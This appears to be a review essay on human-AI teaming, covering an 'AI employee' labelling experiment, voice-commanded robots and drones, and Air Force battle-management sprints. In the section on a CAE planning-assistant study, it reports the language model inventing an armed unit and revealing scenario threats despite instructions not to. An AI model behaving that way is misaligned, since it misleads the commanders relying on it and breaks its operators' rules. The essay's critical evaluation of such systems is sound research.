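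By these standards, a language model is a partner that follows instructions well, reports readily but not always accurately, and is hard to predict. Developers can improve all three without calling it a teammate. They also need to watch the tenth challenge, because coordination takes effort even when everyone is willing. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool. Pairs required to follow a structured procedure for using it together produced lower-quality documents than pairs who used it as they liked.

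### The dispute over the word

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the best-known critic of the teammate idea, argues that computers are not people and cannot bear responsibility, so designers who treat them as colleagues obscure the duties of the people and companies behind them. The metaphor also leads designers to imitate people when they could build on what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or reading hundreds of sensors at once. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools". Etzioni also considers it a mistake to call AI a partner, because doing so treats it as human.

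People who use the models also worry about responsibility. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described delaying or avoiding capable systems because they could not establish who would be responsible for the result. One user-experience researcher said that once a system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". The same interviewees found the teammate idea useful for brainstorming and early design work, where a person would interpret the output before it had any effect, but few of an operator's decisions are provisional in that way.

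In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling AI as a tool or an employee changes how people check its work. They gave human-resources and finance managers the same five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their department's organisational chart, and a third group read that it was Alex, a human employee.

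Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did among managers whose own employers already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, as 23% of those in an earlier survey had reported:

| Managers whose employers list AI agents | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0–100) | 44 | −7 |
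| Asked for a further review | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

These managers checked less well, asked more often for someone else to check, and felt less responsible. Some of the extra requests were sensible, because the researchers paid managers to request a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors. One manager interviewed for the study worked with an agent called Kevin. Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something went wrong, colleagues asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Nobody can discipline Kevin, so when people shift responsibility to the agent, no one is held accountable.

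The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently" started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and someone might reasonably check a familiar assistant less. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check that work any less well. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports 18% fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers but omits that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

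Researchers who study teaming reply that a teammate need not be human or equal. Search-and-rescue workers depend on their dogs without holding them responsible for the search. The National Academies committee likewise wanted humans to stay in charge of any team that includes AI. On this view, the work itself makes people and machines interdependent. If a pilot and an automated system must adjust to each other, designers have to plan for that whatever they call the system. A designer who thinks of the system only as a tool may neglect to show the pilot what it will do next.

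This is a good defence of designing for teamwork, but it does little to justify telling operators that they have a new teammate, because all ten challenges concern what the machine does, and the name doesn't change that. Still, the critics have not shown that the name usually does harm. Most managers in the experiment checked ALEX-3's drafts about as well as the tool's, perhaps because to them "AI employee" was only a phrase. The danger seems greatest where an organisation also gives the AI a job title, a place on the organisation chart and a performance review. Wiles and colleagues recommend that such organisations name a person who answers for each agent's work, and set review standards that prevent managers from asking someone else to check the work instead of checking it themselves.

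## Robots and drones commanded in ordinary language

Teleoperation means steering a robot from a distance, usually with a joystick or stylus and a camera feed, in places people cannot easily reach, such as the deep sea. Robots with two arms are especially hard to steer because one person controlling both arms must attend to two movements at once, while two people controlling one arm each must coordinate with each other.

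An engineering team led from Lancaster University tried another arrangement, in which a single operator drives one robot arm by hand and tells the other what to do. *LLM-Aided Assistive Robot for Single-Operator Bimanual Teleoperation*, by Fei, Ma and colleagues, describes the system. A companion article, *Large language model-driven natural language interaction control framework for single-operator bimanual teleoperation* (2025), adds detail on the same experiment.

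### One arm to steer and one to talk to

The operator holds a stylus attached to a small motorised device. The further the stylus moves from its resting point, the faster the robot's main arm travels and the harder the stylus pushes back, so the operator can feel the speed. To use the other arm, the operator speaks. OpenAI's Whisper program turns the speech into text, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI language model that the team chose for its quick responses, matches the text to one of six skills that engineers programmed in advance:

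- follow the main arm
- mirror the main arm
- move a stated distance in a stated direction
- approach an object
- fetch an object
- hand an object over

To lift a large box, for example, the operator can tell the assistant arm to mirror the main one, then bring both arms to the sides of the box with a single hand movement. The language model can only use existing skills, so if none fits the order, it returns an empty command and the arm stays still. Before the arm moves, the operator hears the plan and can correct it. The word "stop" bypasses the language model and halts the arm immediately.

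Ten graduate students and research staff from engineering and computer science tested the system in a simulation. None had steered two robot arms before. They had to grasp a large object with both arms, carry it without dropping it or causing a collision, and put it down so that it covered at least 70% of a target area. Each participant did the task under three conditions, in random order: alone, with a trained human partner, and with the voice assistant. The team later ran trials on a physical robot.

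| | Alone | With a human partner | With the voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in simulation | 18% | 37% | 63% |
| Average coverage of the target in simulation | 49% | 72% | 86% |
| Box carried successfully by the physical robot | 60% | 40% | 90% |

(The simulation figures for working alone and with a partner follow from the team's reported percentage gains.) Trials with the assistant tended to be quicker, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.117). Participants rated the assistant best on all six NASA-TLX scales, and their mental workload fell by 38–52%.

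Fei and colleagues also built a version that understood only fixed phrases, such as "robot follow now", and its success rate was 52%. About three quarters of the gain over working alone therefore seems to come from handing one arm to software, and only one quarter from understanding ordinary language. The split is rough because the fixed-phrase version was not part of the randomised comparison. People using fixed phrases also needed 3.2 times as many attempts to give their commands as those using ordinary language. The fixed phrases failed mostly on orders like "move it a bit closer", which depend on what the operator said before.

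The results from the physical robot are weaker evidence because they come from ten trials, and nine successes against six could easily be luck. Two people also did worse than one on the physical robot, although they did better in simulation.

### From a spoken order to a moving vehicle

Other systems that take spoken orders work in much the same way. Suppose a technician on a ship tells an underwater vehicle, "Check the anodes on turbine two, but don't get too close." (Anodes are blocks of metal that corrode in place of the turbine's steel.)

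1. **Speech recognition.** Software turns the sound into text, perhaps writing "turbine to" for "turbine two".
2. **Interpretation.** A language model works out the action, the target and any conditions. It can repair "to", because a number should follow "turbine". But "check" could mean photographing the anodes or touching each one with a probe, and "too close" gives no distance. The system should ask: "Photograph them or test them by contact? Is three metres far enough away?" The technician answers, "Photograph them. Three metres is fine."
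3. **Choice of a permitted skill.** The model picks "inspect structure" from a fixed list and fills in the distance. The turbine's position comes from a database, so the model has no chance to make it up.
4. **Safety check.** Conventional software confirms that the vehicle has a working camera, enough battery for the return trip and a route clear of obstacles. The technician approves the plan.
5. **Execution.** Tested control software drives the thrusters.
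6. **Report back.** The technician hears that the vehicle has photographed 14 of 16 anodes and that mussels covered the other two.

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of a system of this kind. The system compares the vehicle's equipment with the needs of the mission, drafts a plan that the operator can revise, and lets the operator approve or edit each command. One test asked for an inspection and a contact test of anodes from a vehicle with no mechanical arm, so only the inspection was possible. The best of three language models, GPT-OSS, recognised this in all five runs when given a list of what each mission required, but in only two of five without the list. The models tended to plan as if the vehicle could do everything. Facts about equipment should therefore come from a database and fixed rules,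 as they do in this system.

In *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework*, Shi, Li and colleagues simulated a fighter pilot who gives free-form orders to unmanned aircraft. A language model matches each order to a library of preset manoeuvres, and the aircraft release weapons only after the pilot authorises it.

### How errors compound

A chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Suppose the software transcribes 98% of orders correctly, the model interprets 95% of those correctly, and the vehicle properly carries out 97% of the orders it has understood. The share of orders that succeed is

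0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.903, or about 90%.

An operator who gives 50 orders in a shift would see about five go wrong.

Measured rates can be much lower. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested only the steps up to interpreting an order, for a swarm of five drones with 13 permitted actions. They generated spoken orders with synthetic voices in 11 accents, transcribed them with Whisper and had a small language model identify the action and the intended drone or team.

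| | Right action | Right drone or team | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Background noise | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

If the two kinds of error were independent, both parts would be right in 69% of orders in clean audio (0.915 × 0.754), close to the measured 70.5%. Ameri and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving the drone's name out of 15% of the orders and corrupting the action in another 5%. Some of the synthetic speech was also hard for people to understand. No human operators took part, and people under stress may speak even less clearly.

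Many errors came from words that sound alike. Whisper wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red", and transcribed one order for "drone four" to zoom in as "Drone person". Telling the model to expect such mistakes raised the share of fully correct orders in noise from 42.5% to 62.9%. Word choice also matters, since the system almost always recognised "altitude" but did badly with "zoom". Designers can make the system more reliable by having operators use long, distinctive words, but operators then lose some of the freedom that ordinary language was supposed to bring.

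Even a perfect transcript can be ambiguous. "Stop what you are doing" might mean "suspend", which makes the drone hover, or "abort", which makes it return or land.

### What a confirmation costs and saves

The obvious safeguard is for the system to read each order back and wait for a "yes". In the 90% example, the system misunderstands 6.9 of every 100 orders (1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069). If each confirmation takes four seconds and the operator notices four in five of the misunderstandings, confirming all 100 orders takes 400 seconds and prevents about 5.5 wrong actions, which is about 72 seconds for each one prevented. The chain's success rate rises from 90% to nearly 96%, assuming that the corrected orders get through. It can't reach 100%, partly because a read-back doesn't prevent failures in execution.

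Whether confirmation is worth 72 seconds depends on how much time a mistake would waste. A robot arm that starts in the wrong direction may delay the operator by five seconds, so confirming every movement wastes time. An underwater vehicle that sets out for the wrong turbine may lose half an hour, and 5.5 such mistakes would take nearly three hours.

Confirming only doubtful orders takes less time than confirming all of them. If the system queries 15 orders in 100, and these include five of the seven it has misunderstood, the confirmations take one minute and catch four errors, or 15 seconds per error caught. Ameri and colleagues designed a system that carries out an order if the model's confidence is high, asks for confirmation if it is moderate, and asks the operator to repeat the order if it is low. In the Lancaster tests, confirming ambiguous orders cut critical errors by 67%. However,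 a language model may have high confidence in an order it has misunderstood, and the system would then carry it out without asking.

Operators may also stop listening. If 13 of every 14 read-backs are correct, saying "yes" soon becomes a habit, and an operator who catches only two in five errors spends twice as much time per error caught. This is another reason to keep questions rare.

Emergency orders need different treatment. Ameri and colleagues require confirmation of "abort" even when the model is confident, while the Lancaster arm executes "stop" without confirmation. Both choices make sense, because an arm that stops needlessly loses a few seconds, but a drone that lands by mistake may come down in the sea. The best solution for drones is probably to hover immediately on command but require confirmation before landing.

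### Demonstrations and measured results

Many reports show that a machine can follow a spoken or written order but do not measure how this affects the operator. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models from five companies each received one message telling them to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, fly one metre that way and land. All ten combinations of model and GPS-guided drone succeeded, though some needed more than one attempt. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that sends out several drones in response to a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". The paper reports 255 simulated missions, with no human participants.

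In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots watched clips of missions but did not fly any drones themselves. They preferred the system under test, UAV-GPT, to a simpler design that used a single language-model agent without external tools. Delays weakened that preference for complex tasks.

Studies with human operators mostly find that the work feels easier when they can give commands in ordinary language. In *DiffusionCinema* (2026), ten people filmed three camera moves with a drone, once with a remote controller and once by writing a prompt. Average workload was 58.1 with the controller and 21.6 with the prompt, but people who write a prompt no longer fly the drone, so they have much less work to do. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) found a smaller benefit without any use of language. People who guided a simulated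 swarm by giving high-level commands to a "shepherd" robot reported a workload of 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 for direct steering. As with the Lancaster arm, some of the reduction in workload seems to come from delegating the task rather than from using language.

The most ambitious study is *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its system plans emergency work, such as firefighting and rescuing casualties, for a mixed fleet of drones and ground robots. A language model proposes the steps, formal rules fix the order of tasks, and an optimisation program assigns the robots. Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, compared the system with planning by hand. The non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48, and the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to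 0.79. In trials with physical robots, workload fell from 7.5 to 3.3, but in another comparison in the same article it fell only from 2.6 to 2.3, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, a single operator supervised 40 robots, but made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds, and could hardly have examined each decision. In a test with physical robots, three operators shared eight machines. Without human verification, the quality score of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9, so the system still needed the operator's attention. The interface also combined typed text with maps, drag-and-drop and direct steering, so the study can't isolate the effect of language.

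For underwater vehicles, the best user evidence comes from *Word2Wave* (2024), in which people programmed missions by speaking or typing and saw the resulting route on a map. Programming a mission this way took them less than a tenth of the time it took with commercial software. This use of language is promising because operators can correct a misunderstanding before the vehicle enters the water.

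The American military hopes for larger gains. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for unmanned vehicles (DIU, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the programme had moved forward by November, and a Navy officer involved said it would "cut operator workload". The announcement included no measurements.

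Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that people who work with military robots are moving from control to command, where they state an intent and leave the execution to others. This would change what their job consists of, but the argument is conceptual. Command by intent also depends on shared understanding, and Strachan warns in *Team Players* that language models fill gaps with assumptions and that small differences in phrasing can change an order's meaning.

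Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or its weapons. That limit is sensible, but the model could still cause harm by mistranslating an order, even if the drones carried out its instructions perfectly. All the errors that Ameri and colleagues measured arose in translation.

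### When language is the wrong channel

Adding speech can make an operator slower. Zhang, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement*, had 40 people wear headsets and move a virtual robot arm with their hands while a real arm copied it. Participants had five minutes to place six coloured cubes. They placed an average of 4.60 with gestures alone. When they had to start with a spoken order that sent the arm to a cube and then switch to gestures, they placed an average of 3.60, and most ran out of time. Some complained that the system did not understand their accents, and it gave no feedback when it missed the word that activated it. Speech did make the task less physically tiring. The language model was tiny, and a better one might have helped, but it could not have recovered words that the microphone or the speech recogniser missed.

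Language is especially bad for continuous steering. A pilot holding a vehicle steady in a current makes small corrections constantly, and the vehicle drifts in the time it takes to say "left a little, now back." A joystick sends direction and speed together, and a stylus like the one in Lancaster also lets the operator feel resistance. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) found that 14 people finished a course 19.4% faster when they steered with their upper bodies than with a hand-held transmitter, though it was more physically demanding.

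Exact positions are also awkward to say. Specifying a location to within about ten metres takes roughly 12 digits of latitude and longitude. If the software recognizes each digit correctly 98% of the time, it gets all 12 right only 78% of the time (0.98 to the twelfth power). Operators can avoid this problem by tapping the location on a map.

Noise makes spoken commands less reliable and slower. In the Lancaster tests, recognition accuracy fell from 94% in quiet conditions to 71% at 75 decibels, while the average delay rose from 320 to 580 milliseconds. If an operator takes half a second to say "stop", a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about eight metres between the start of the word and the system's response in quiet conditions, and nearly 11 metres in noise. A physical stop button is faster, and it also works for an operator whose accented speech the software can't recognise.

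| Channel | Works well for | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick or stylus | Continuous steering, contact with objects, quick corrections | The connection is slow or one person has many robots |
| Map | Exact places, routes and search areas | The order has conditions that are hard to draw |
| Gestures | Grasping and pointing | The work goes on long enough to tire the operator |
| Language | Goals, conditions, exceptions and questions | The place must be exact, the room is loud or time is short |

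People seem to divide the work between language and other kinds of input when they can. In a study described in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), 94% of users preferred gestures and immersive displays for grasping objects but found language more intuitive for navigation. About half favoured a combination. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), eight of 12 participants ended up mixing kinds of input, for instance by saying "make a shelf here" while touching the wall. They could then show the position without having to describe it, and use words to explain the purpose, which is hard to convey by touch.

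Under water, the right mix also depends on how the vehicle is connected. *AQUAACT* (2026) reports that human pilots still fly the vehicles in most underwater operations of this kind, using the onboard camera. They can do this through a cable, but a vehicle without one usually communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, its signal takes two seconds to reach the pilot and the pilot's correction takes two more to get back, which is far too slow for steering. But a four-second delay hardly affects the order to photograph the anodes on turbine two.

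## Battle managers choosing among machine-made plans

Some military software proposes plans, and a person chooses among them. The US Air Force has tested such software with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight from a control centre or a radar plane.

When a report of an enemy missile launcher comes in, the battle manager has to find out which aircraft carry a suitable weapon and have enough fuel, what defends the launcher, whether cloud will get in the way and whether civilians are nearby. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, explains in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that harder tasks may need weapons on two different aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link, and that finding all of these is slow. The resulting plan, called a course of action, sets out a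 sequence of steps towards the commander's aim.

### Two-week sprints in Las Vegas

Since April 2025 the Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and one Air Force team build software for a small part of the battle manager's job, while battle managers test it and tell them what is wrong with it. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the first three sprints dealt with one of them.

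According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian crews in the first sprint worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools and training, then a similar but not identical one with the new software. Assessors compared the two to measure the software's effect.

The table shows the main published results. The figures for the second sprint come from an interview with Major General Robert Claude in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and those for the third come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. In May 2026, the Air Force chained together tools for all three decisions. The figures for that event are one captain's estimate, reported in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*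 (2026).

| Sprint | Decision | People alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Which actions are possible and permitted | Not published | Decision time down seven-fold, three times as many valid solutions |
| July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 16 minutes, 3 plans | 8 seconds, 10 plans |
| September 2025 | Full course of action | 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
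| May 2026 | All three in sequence | 50–60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in the same time |
| July 2026 | Trade-offs with no perfect answer | Not published | Not published |

The Air Force has published less as the series has gone on. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, said data analysis from the May event was "ongoing" and the first trends resembled earlier results. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's release on the July sprint, contains no figures for speed, viability or workload. It reports that a Space Force member led the crew and that competing companies' tools ran together on a government-owned interface. It also quotes a scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's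 mental resources.

### Which tools used language models?

Hardly anyone has said whether the tools in these experiments used language models. The Air Force keeps the participating companies anonymous, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* calls the tools in the first sprint "agentic AI" without identifying the type of model. One company, Raft, demonstrated a platform at DASH that combined AI agents with language models, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, but the Air Force has not published results for individual companies. In the release on the third sprint, Ohlund mentions language models only as a general source of hallucinations. The Air Force's call for participants in the July 2026 sprint, which FedOps (2026) reproduces,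 invites "many different AI/automation approaches".

None of the DASH figures can therefore count as a result for language models. Some of the work also suits conventional software, which can compare lists of available weapons and targets and produce thousands of combinations very quickly.

The sprints still matter because battle managers have the same job whatever kind of program wrote the plans. A language model might make that job harder by adding persuasive arguments. In the second sprint, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions. In several of the experiments with physicians, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive as well.

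### Comparing 97% with 48%

The best-known result compares the best machine with typical humans. Seven teams built software for the third sprint, but the release gives a viability figure only for the best tool. If the seven tools had scored 97, 85, 80, 70, 65, 55 and 45%, the average would have been 71%, and the headline would have been the same. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

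Henley also doesn't report how many plans each percentage is based on, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. If the best tool produced 30 plans and 29 were viable, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to 99%. That would still be far above 48%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

Preparation also explains some of the best tool's advantage over the crews. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained how the tool got its score. Crews and companies all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating a given target. The winning company had put all the data into a common format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The crews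 had to remember the material under deliberate time pressure, and they often forgot or confused it. Reliable recall is a real advantage of computers, but the tool's time of under a minute leaves out the hours people spent preparing the data. In a war, the data would keep changing and someone would have to prepare them again.

The crews were also working outside their training, since most knew air operations and the problems involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said the organisers had chosen such problems to stretch the crews. The crews also had to use unclassified imitations of the networks and performance data they knew, because getting new software approved for the classified ones can take months. The 48% score therefore reflects a hard and unfamiliar test, and people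 might do much better at planning an ordinary airstrike.

The order of the tests could also have favored the software. In the first sprint, crews worked without the tools before using them, so practice could account for part of the gain, though it is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. In the second sprint, the programmers repeatedly tested their software in 45-minute simulations with battle managers beside them, and some companies ran through the simulation themselves under an airman's instruction. Software tuned so closely to one set of scenarios may do worse on others.

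The times of eight seconds and "under a minute" also cover only the machine's production of plans, and a person still had to choose one. If a battle manager needs five minutes to check a plan that took one minute to generate, the whole decision takes six minutes instead of 19, so it is about three times as fast, not 19 times. In the two results that seem to include the person's work, the gains are five- to seven-fold.

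Those are still large gains. A battle manager who completes five or six tasks in the time one used to take has a different job, because there is no longer time to build each plan by hand. But Captain Adam Sochia, who gave that estimate, was comparing the crew's work with its own work a week earlier and did not say how many of the extra plans were good.

### What the general saw

The Department of War's September 2025 release on the second sprint, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In the release, Colonel Jonathan Zall, another leader of the programme, says the sprint proved that human-machine teaming is "no longer theoretical".

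A few days later, General Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave The War Zone a less enthusiastic account. The machines were faster and produced more plans, but these "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the general said, a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon when clouds would keep it from working properly. The general added that two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks, and that a human would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

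Both accounts can be true, because a machine can match the human error rate and still give people many more bad plans to weed out. At an error rate of 30%, a crew that writes three plans will have about one bad one, while a tool that writes 300 will have about 90. "On par with human performance" may also be a low standard, since more than half of the crews' own plans in the third sprint were not viable.

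The general's example also casts some doubt on the 97% from the third sprint. The simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed or that a flight was late. A plan to fire an infrared weapon through cloud might have passed as viable unless an organiser mentioned the cloud. Ohlund said nobody observed hallucinations in that sprint, but a plan can ignore the weather without containing a false statement. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to execute.

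The published numbers for the second sprint are also inconsistent. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold speedup, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster, and an airman who took part put the time without software at about ten minutes. The release reports a 30-fold increase in plans, but going from three plans to ten is about a three-fold increase. The figures may come from different tools or different ways of counting. They show that the software was much faster, but the size of the speedup will remain unclear until the Air Force publishes its method.

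### The cost of checking 300 plans

According to the release, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a battle manager would need two and a half hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem, and 50 hours to read them for all 20. A plan with several aircraft would probably take longer than 30 seconds to read.

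A battle manager with twenty problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to look at six of 300 solutions. Although the manager is formally free to choose any of the 300, the realistic choice is among the few that the software ranks highest.

Reading only six would be fairly safe if their errors were unrelated. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time. If each recommendation failed independently, the chance that all six were bad would be

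0.3⁶ = 0.0007, or less than one in 1,000.

But that company's errors were not independent. The Air Force found that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused about two thirds of the invalid recommendations, or perhaps more. A tool that ignores cloud cover can recommend infrared weapons in all six of its top plans, and a battle manager may take the repetition as confirmation.

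More plans also bring less and less benefit. Suppose that the quality of plans is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that the battle manager always recognises the best one. The best of *n* plans then scores, on average,

100 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

This gives 75 points for three plans, 91 for ten and 99.7 for 300. Going from three plans to ten adds 16 points and takes three and a half more minutes of reading. Going from ten to 300 adds only about nine points and takes another 145 minutes, and the missile launcher may have driven away by then. In practice, people do not always recognise the best plan, which makes the longer list even less attractive.

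Ohlund still has a reasonable argument for generating many plans. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, intelligence and protection. If the situation changes, a machine that has already explored the alternatives can offer another plan at once, and nobody has to read them all in advance. But the battle manager will then have even less time to check the new plan.

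The software can also suggest options that people would miss, which is probably the best reason to want it. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager asked to investigate something thinks of a reconnaissance plane, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Battle managers are therefore least able to judge the suggestions that add the most. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators who check a computer's decisions. Crews whose own plans failed more than half the time in the third sprint may be better at spotting bad plans than at writing good ones, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

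A conventional program with reliable data can do some of the checking by rejecting every plan that fails on fuel, range, weather or the rules of engagement. It can also group near-identical plans and display three or four substantially different ones, each with the assumption most likely to make it fail. The battle manager could then spend the three minutes on questions such as whether the risk to a crew is worth taking. To find out how well battle managers catch the remaining flaws, the Air Force could plant flawed plans among sound ones, as researchers in Lahore did with medical advice, and count how many they approve.

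### A language model as planning assistant

The DASH releases mention workload measurements but give no results. The clearest published figures come from a small study whose software was certainly a language model. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant built at CAE, a simulator company, with advice from a British defence laboratory.

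Ten CAE employees had to protect a simulated industrial site with one drone, one patrol boat, one security guard, one armed unit and one emergency vehicle. Reports of possible threats appeared on a map, and the participant sent a unit to investigate each report and, if necessary, another to resolve the threat. A suspicious figure might turn out to be an intruder or a lost civilian.

The assistant used three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 wrote an overall plan using the site's rules and American army manuals. Whenever something changed, the faster o1-mini used this plan to suggest a next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered the participant's typed questions. Each participant worked both with and without the assistant, facing either five threats in succession or 14 that could overlap, and the order of these four conditions varied.

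| | 5 threats, alone | 5 threats, with assistant | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time looking at the simulation | 363 seconds | 269 seconds | 386 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

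The assistant did not help. When there were 14 threats, people who had it investigated significantly fewer of them, leaving about two more unexamined in each run. They resolved about as many threats as without it and did not respond faster. Workload was higher on average with the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

A likely cause is that participants spent about a fifth of their time, as measured by an eye tracker, looking at the assistant's window, where the advice appeared as full sentences, and correspondingly less time looking at the map. They put only about one substantial question to the assistant per run, so they spent most of this time reading rather than conversing. A battle manager or guard commander who is already short of time loses a few seconds of watching the situation for every sentence of advice they read.

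Participants' trust in the assistant fell by a quarter when the work got busier. Price and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the design, but participants may also have been right to trust it less, because the assistant had no information about where the units were. When threats came one at a time, it only had to name a suitable unit. When threats overlapped, participants had to decide which to deal with first, and advice that didn't account for distance deserved less trust.

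Most of the assistant's suggestions looked credible to the researchers, who read the logs but did not formally score accuracy. Some were plainly wrong. The assistant said the site's main entrance was on the north side, though nobody had told it this and the map shows water there. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it answered yes, though its instructions listed only one. It also had access to the scenario files and would reveal threats that had not yet happened if someone asked. Instructions not to do so did not reliably stop it. Inventing an armed unit is worse than suggesting a clumsy plan, because a commander who believes the unit exists might send the only real one elsewhere.

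None of the study's ten participants had military experience, and the task was so simple that the same approach worked for almost every threat, which left little for an adviser to add. The study is also limited by its use of models from 2024, since today's are much stronger. A better model would invent fewer units, but it would not by itself reduce the time people spend reading. To reduce that time, the designer has to put the advice on the map, perhaps as a highlighted unit and a line to the threat, and show the text only to those who ask for it.

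### Smaller headquarters

Battle managers work in small crews, but commanders of larger forces have staffs, sometimes of hundreds of people, to gather information and prepare plans. Several writers now propose shrinking these staffs. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues that headquarters have grown with every new kind of warfare until coordination cancels much of the benefit, and that agents built on language models could take over routine staff tasks. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that China can easily disrupt a large central staff with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. A command post with fewer people is easier to move and hide.

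The most striking evidence that such savings are possible comes from targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform that has since reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war, did work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. That comparison spans 19 years of other improvements, and language models are unlikely to have contributed much by 2022. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect savings of the same order in planning daily air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They see access to data as the main obstacle, because much of what the software needs is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. A headquarters would have to prepare data continually, as the winning company did once for the third sprint, and some of the people it saved on planning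 would end up doing that work.

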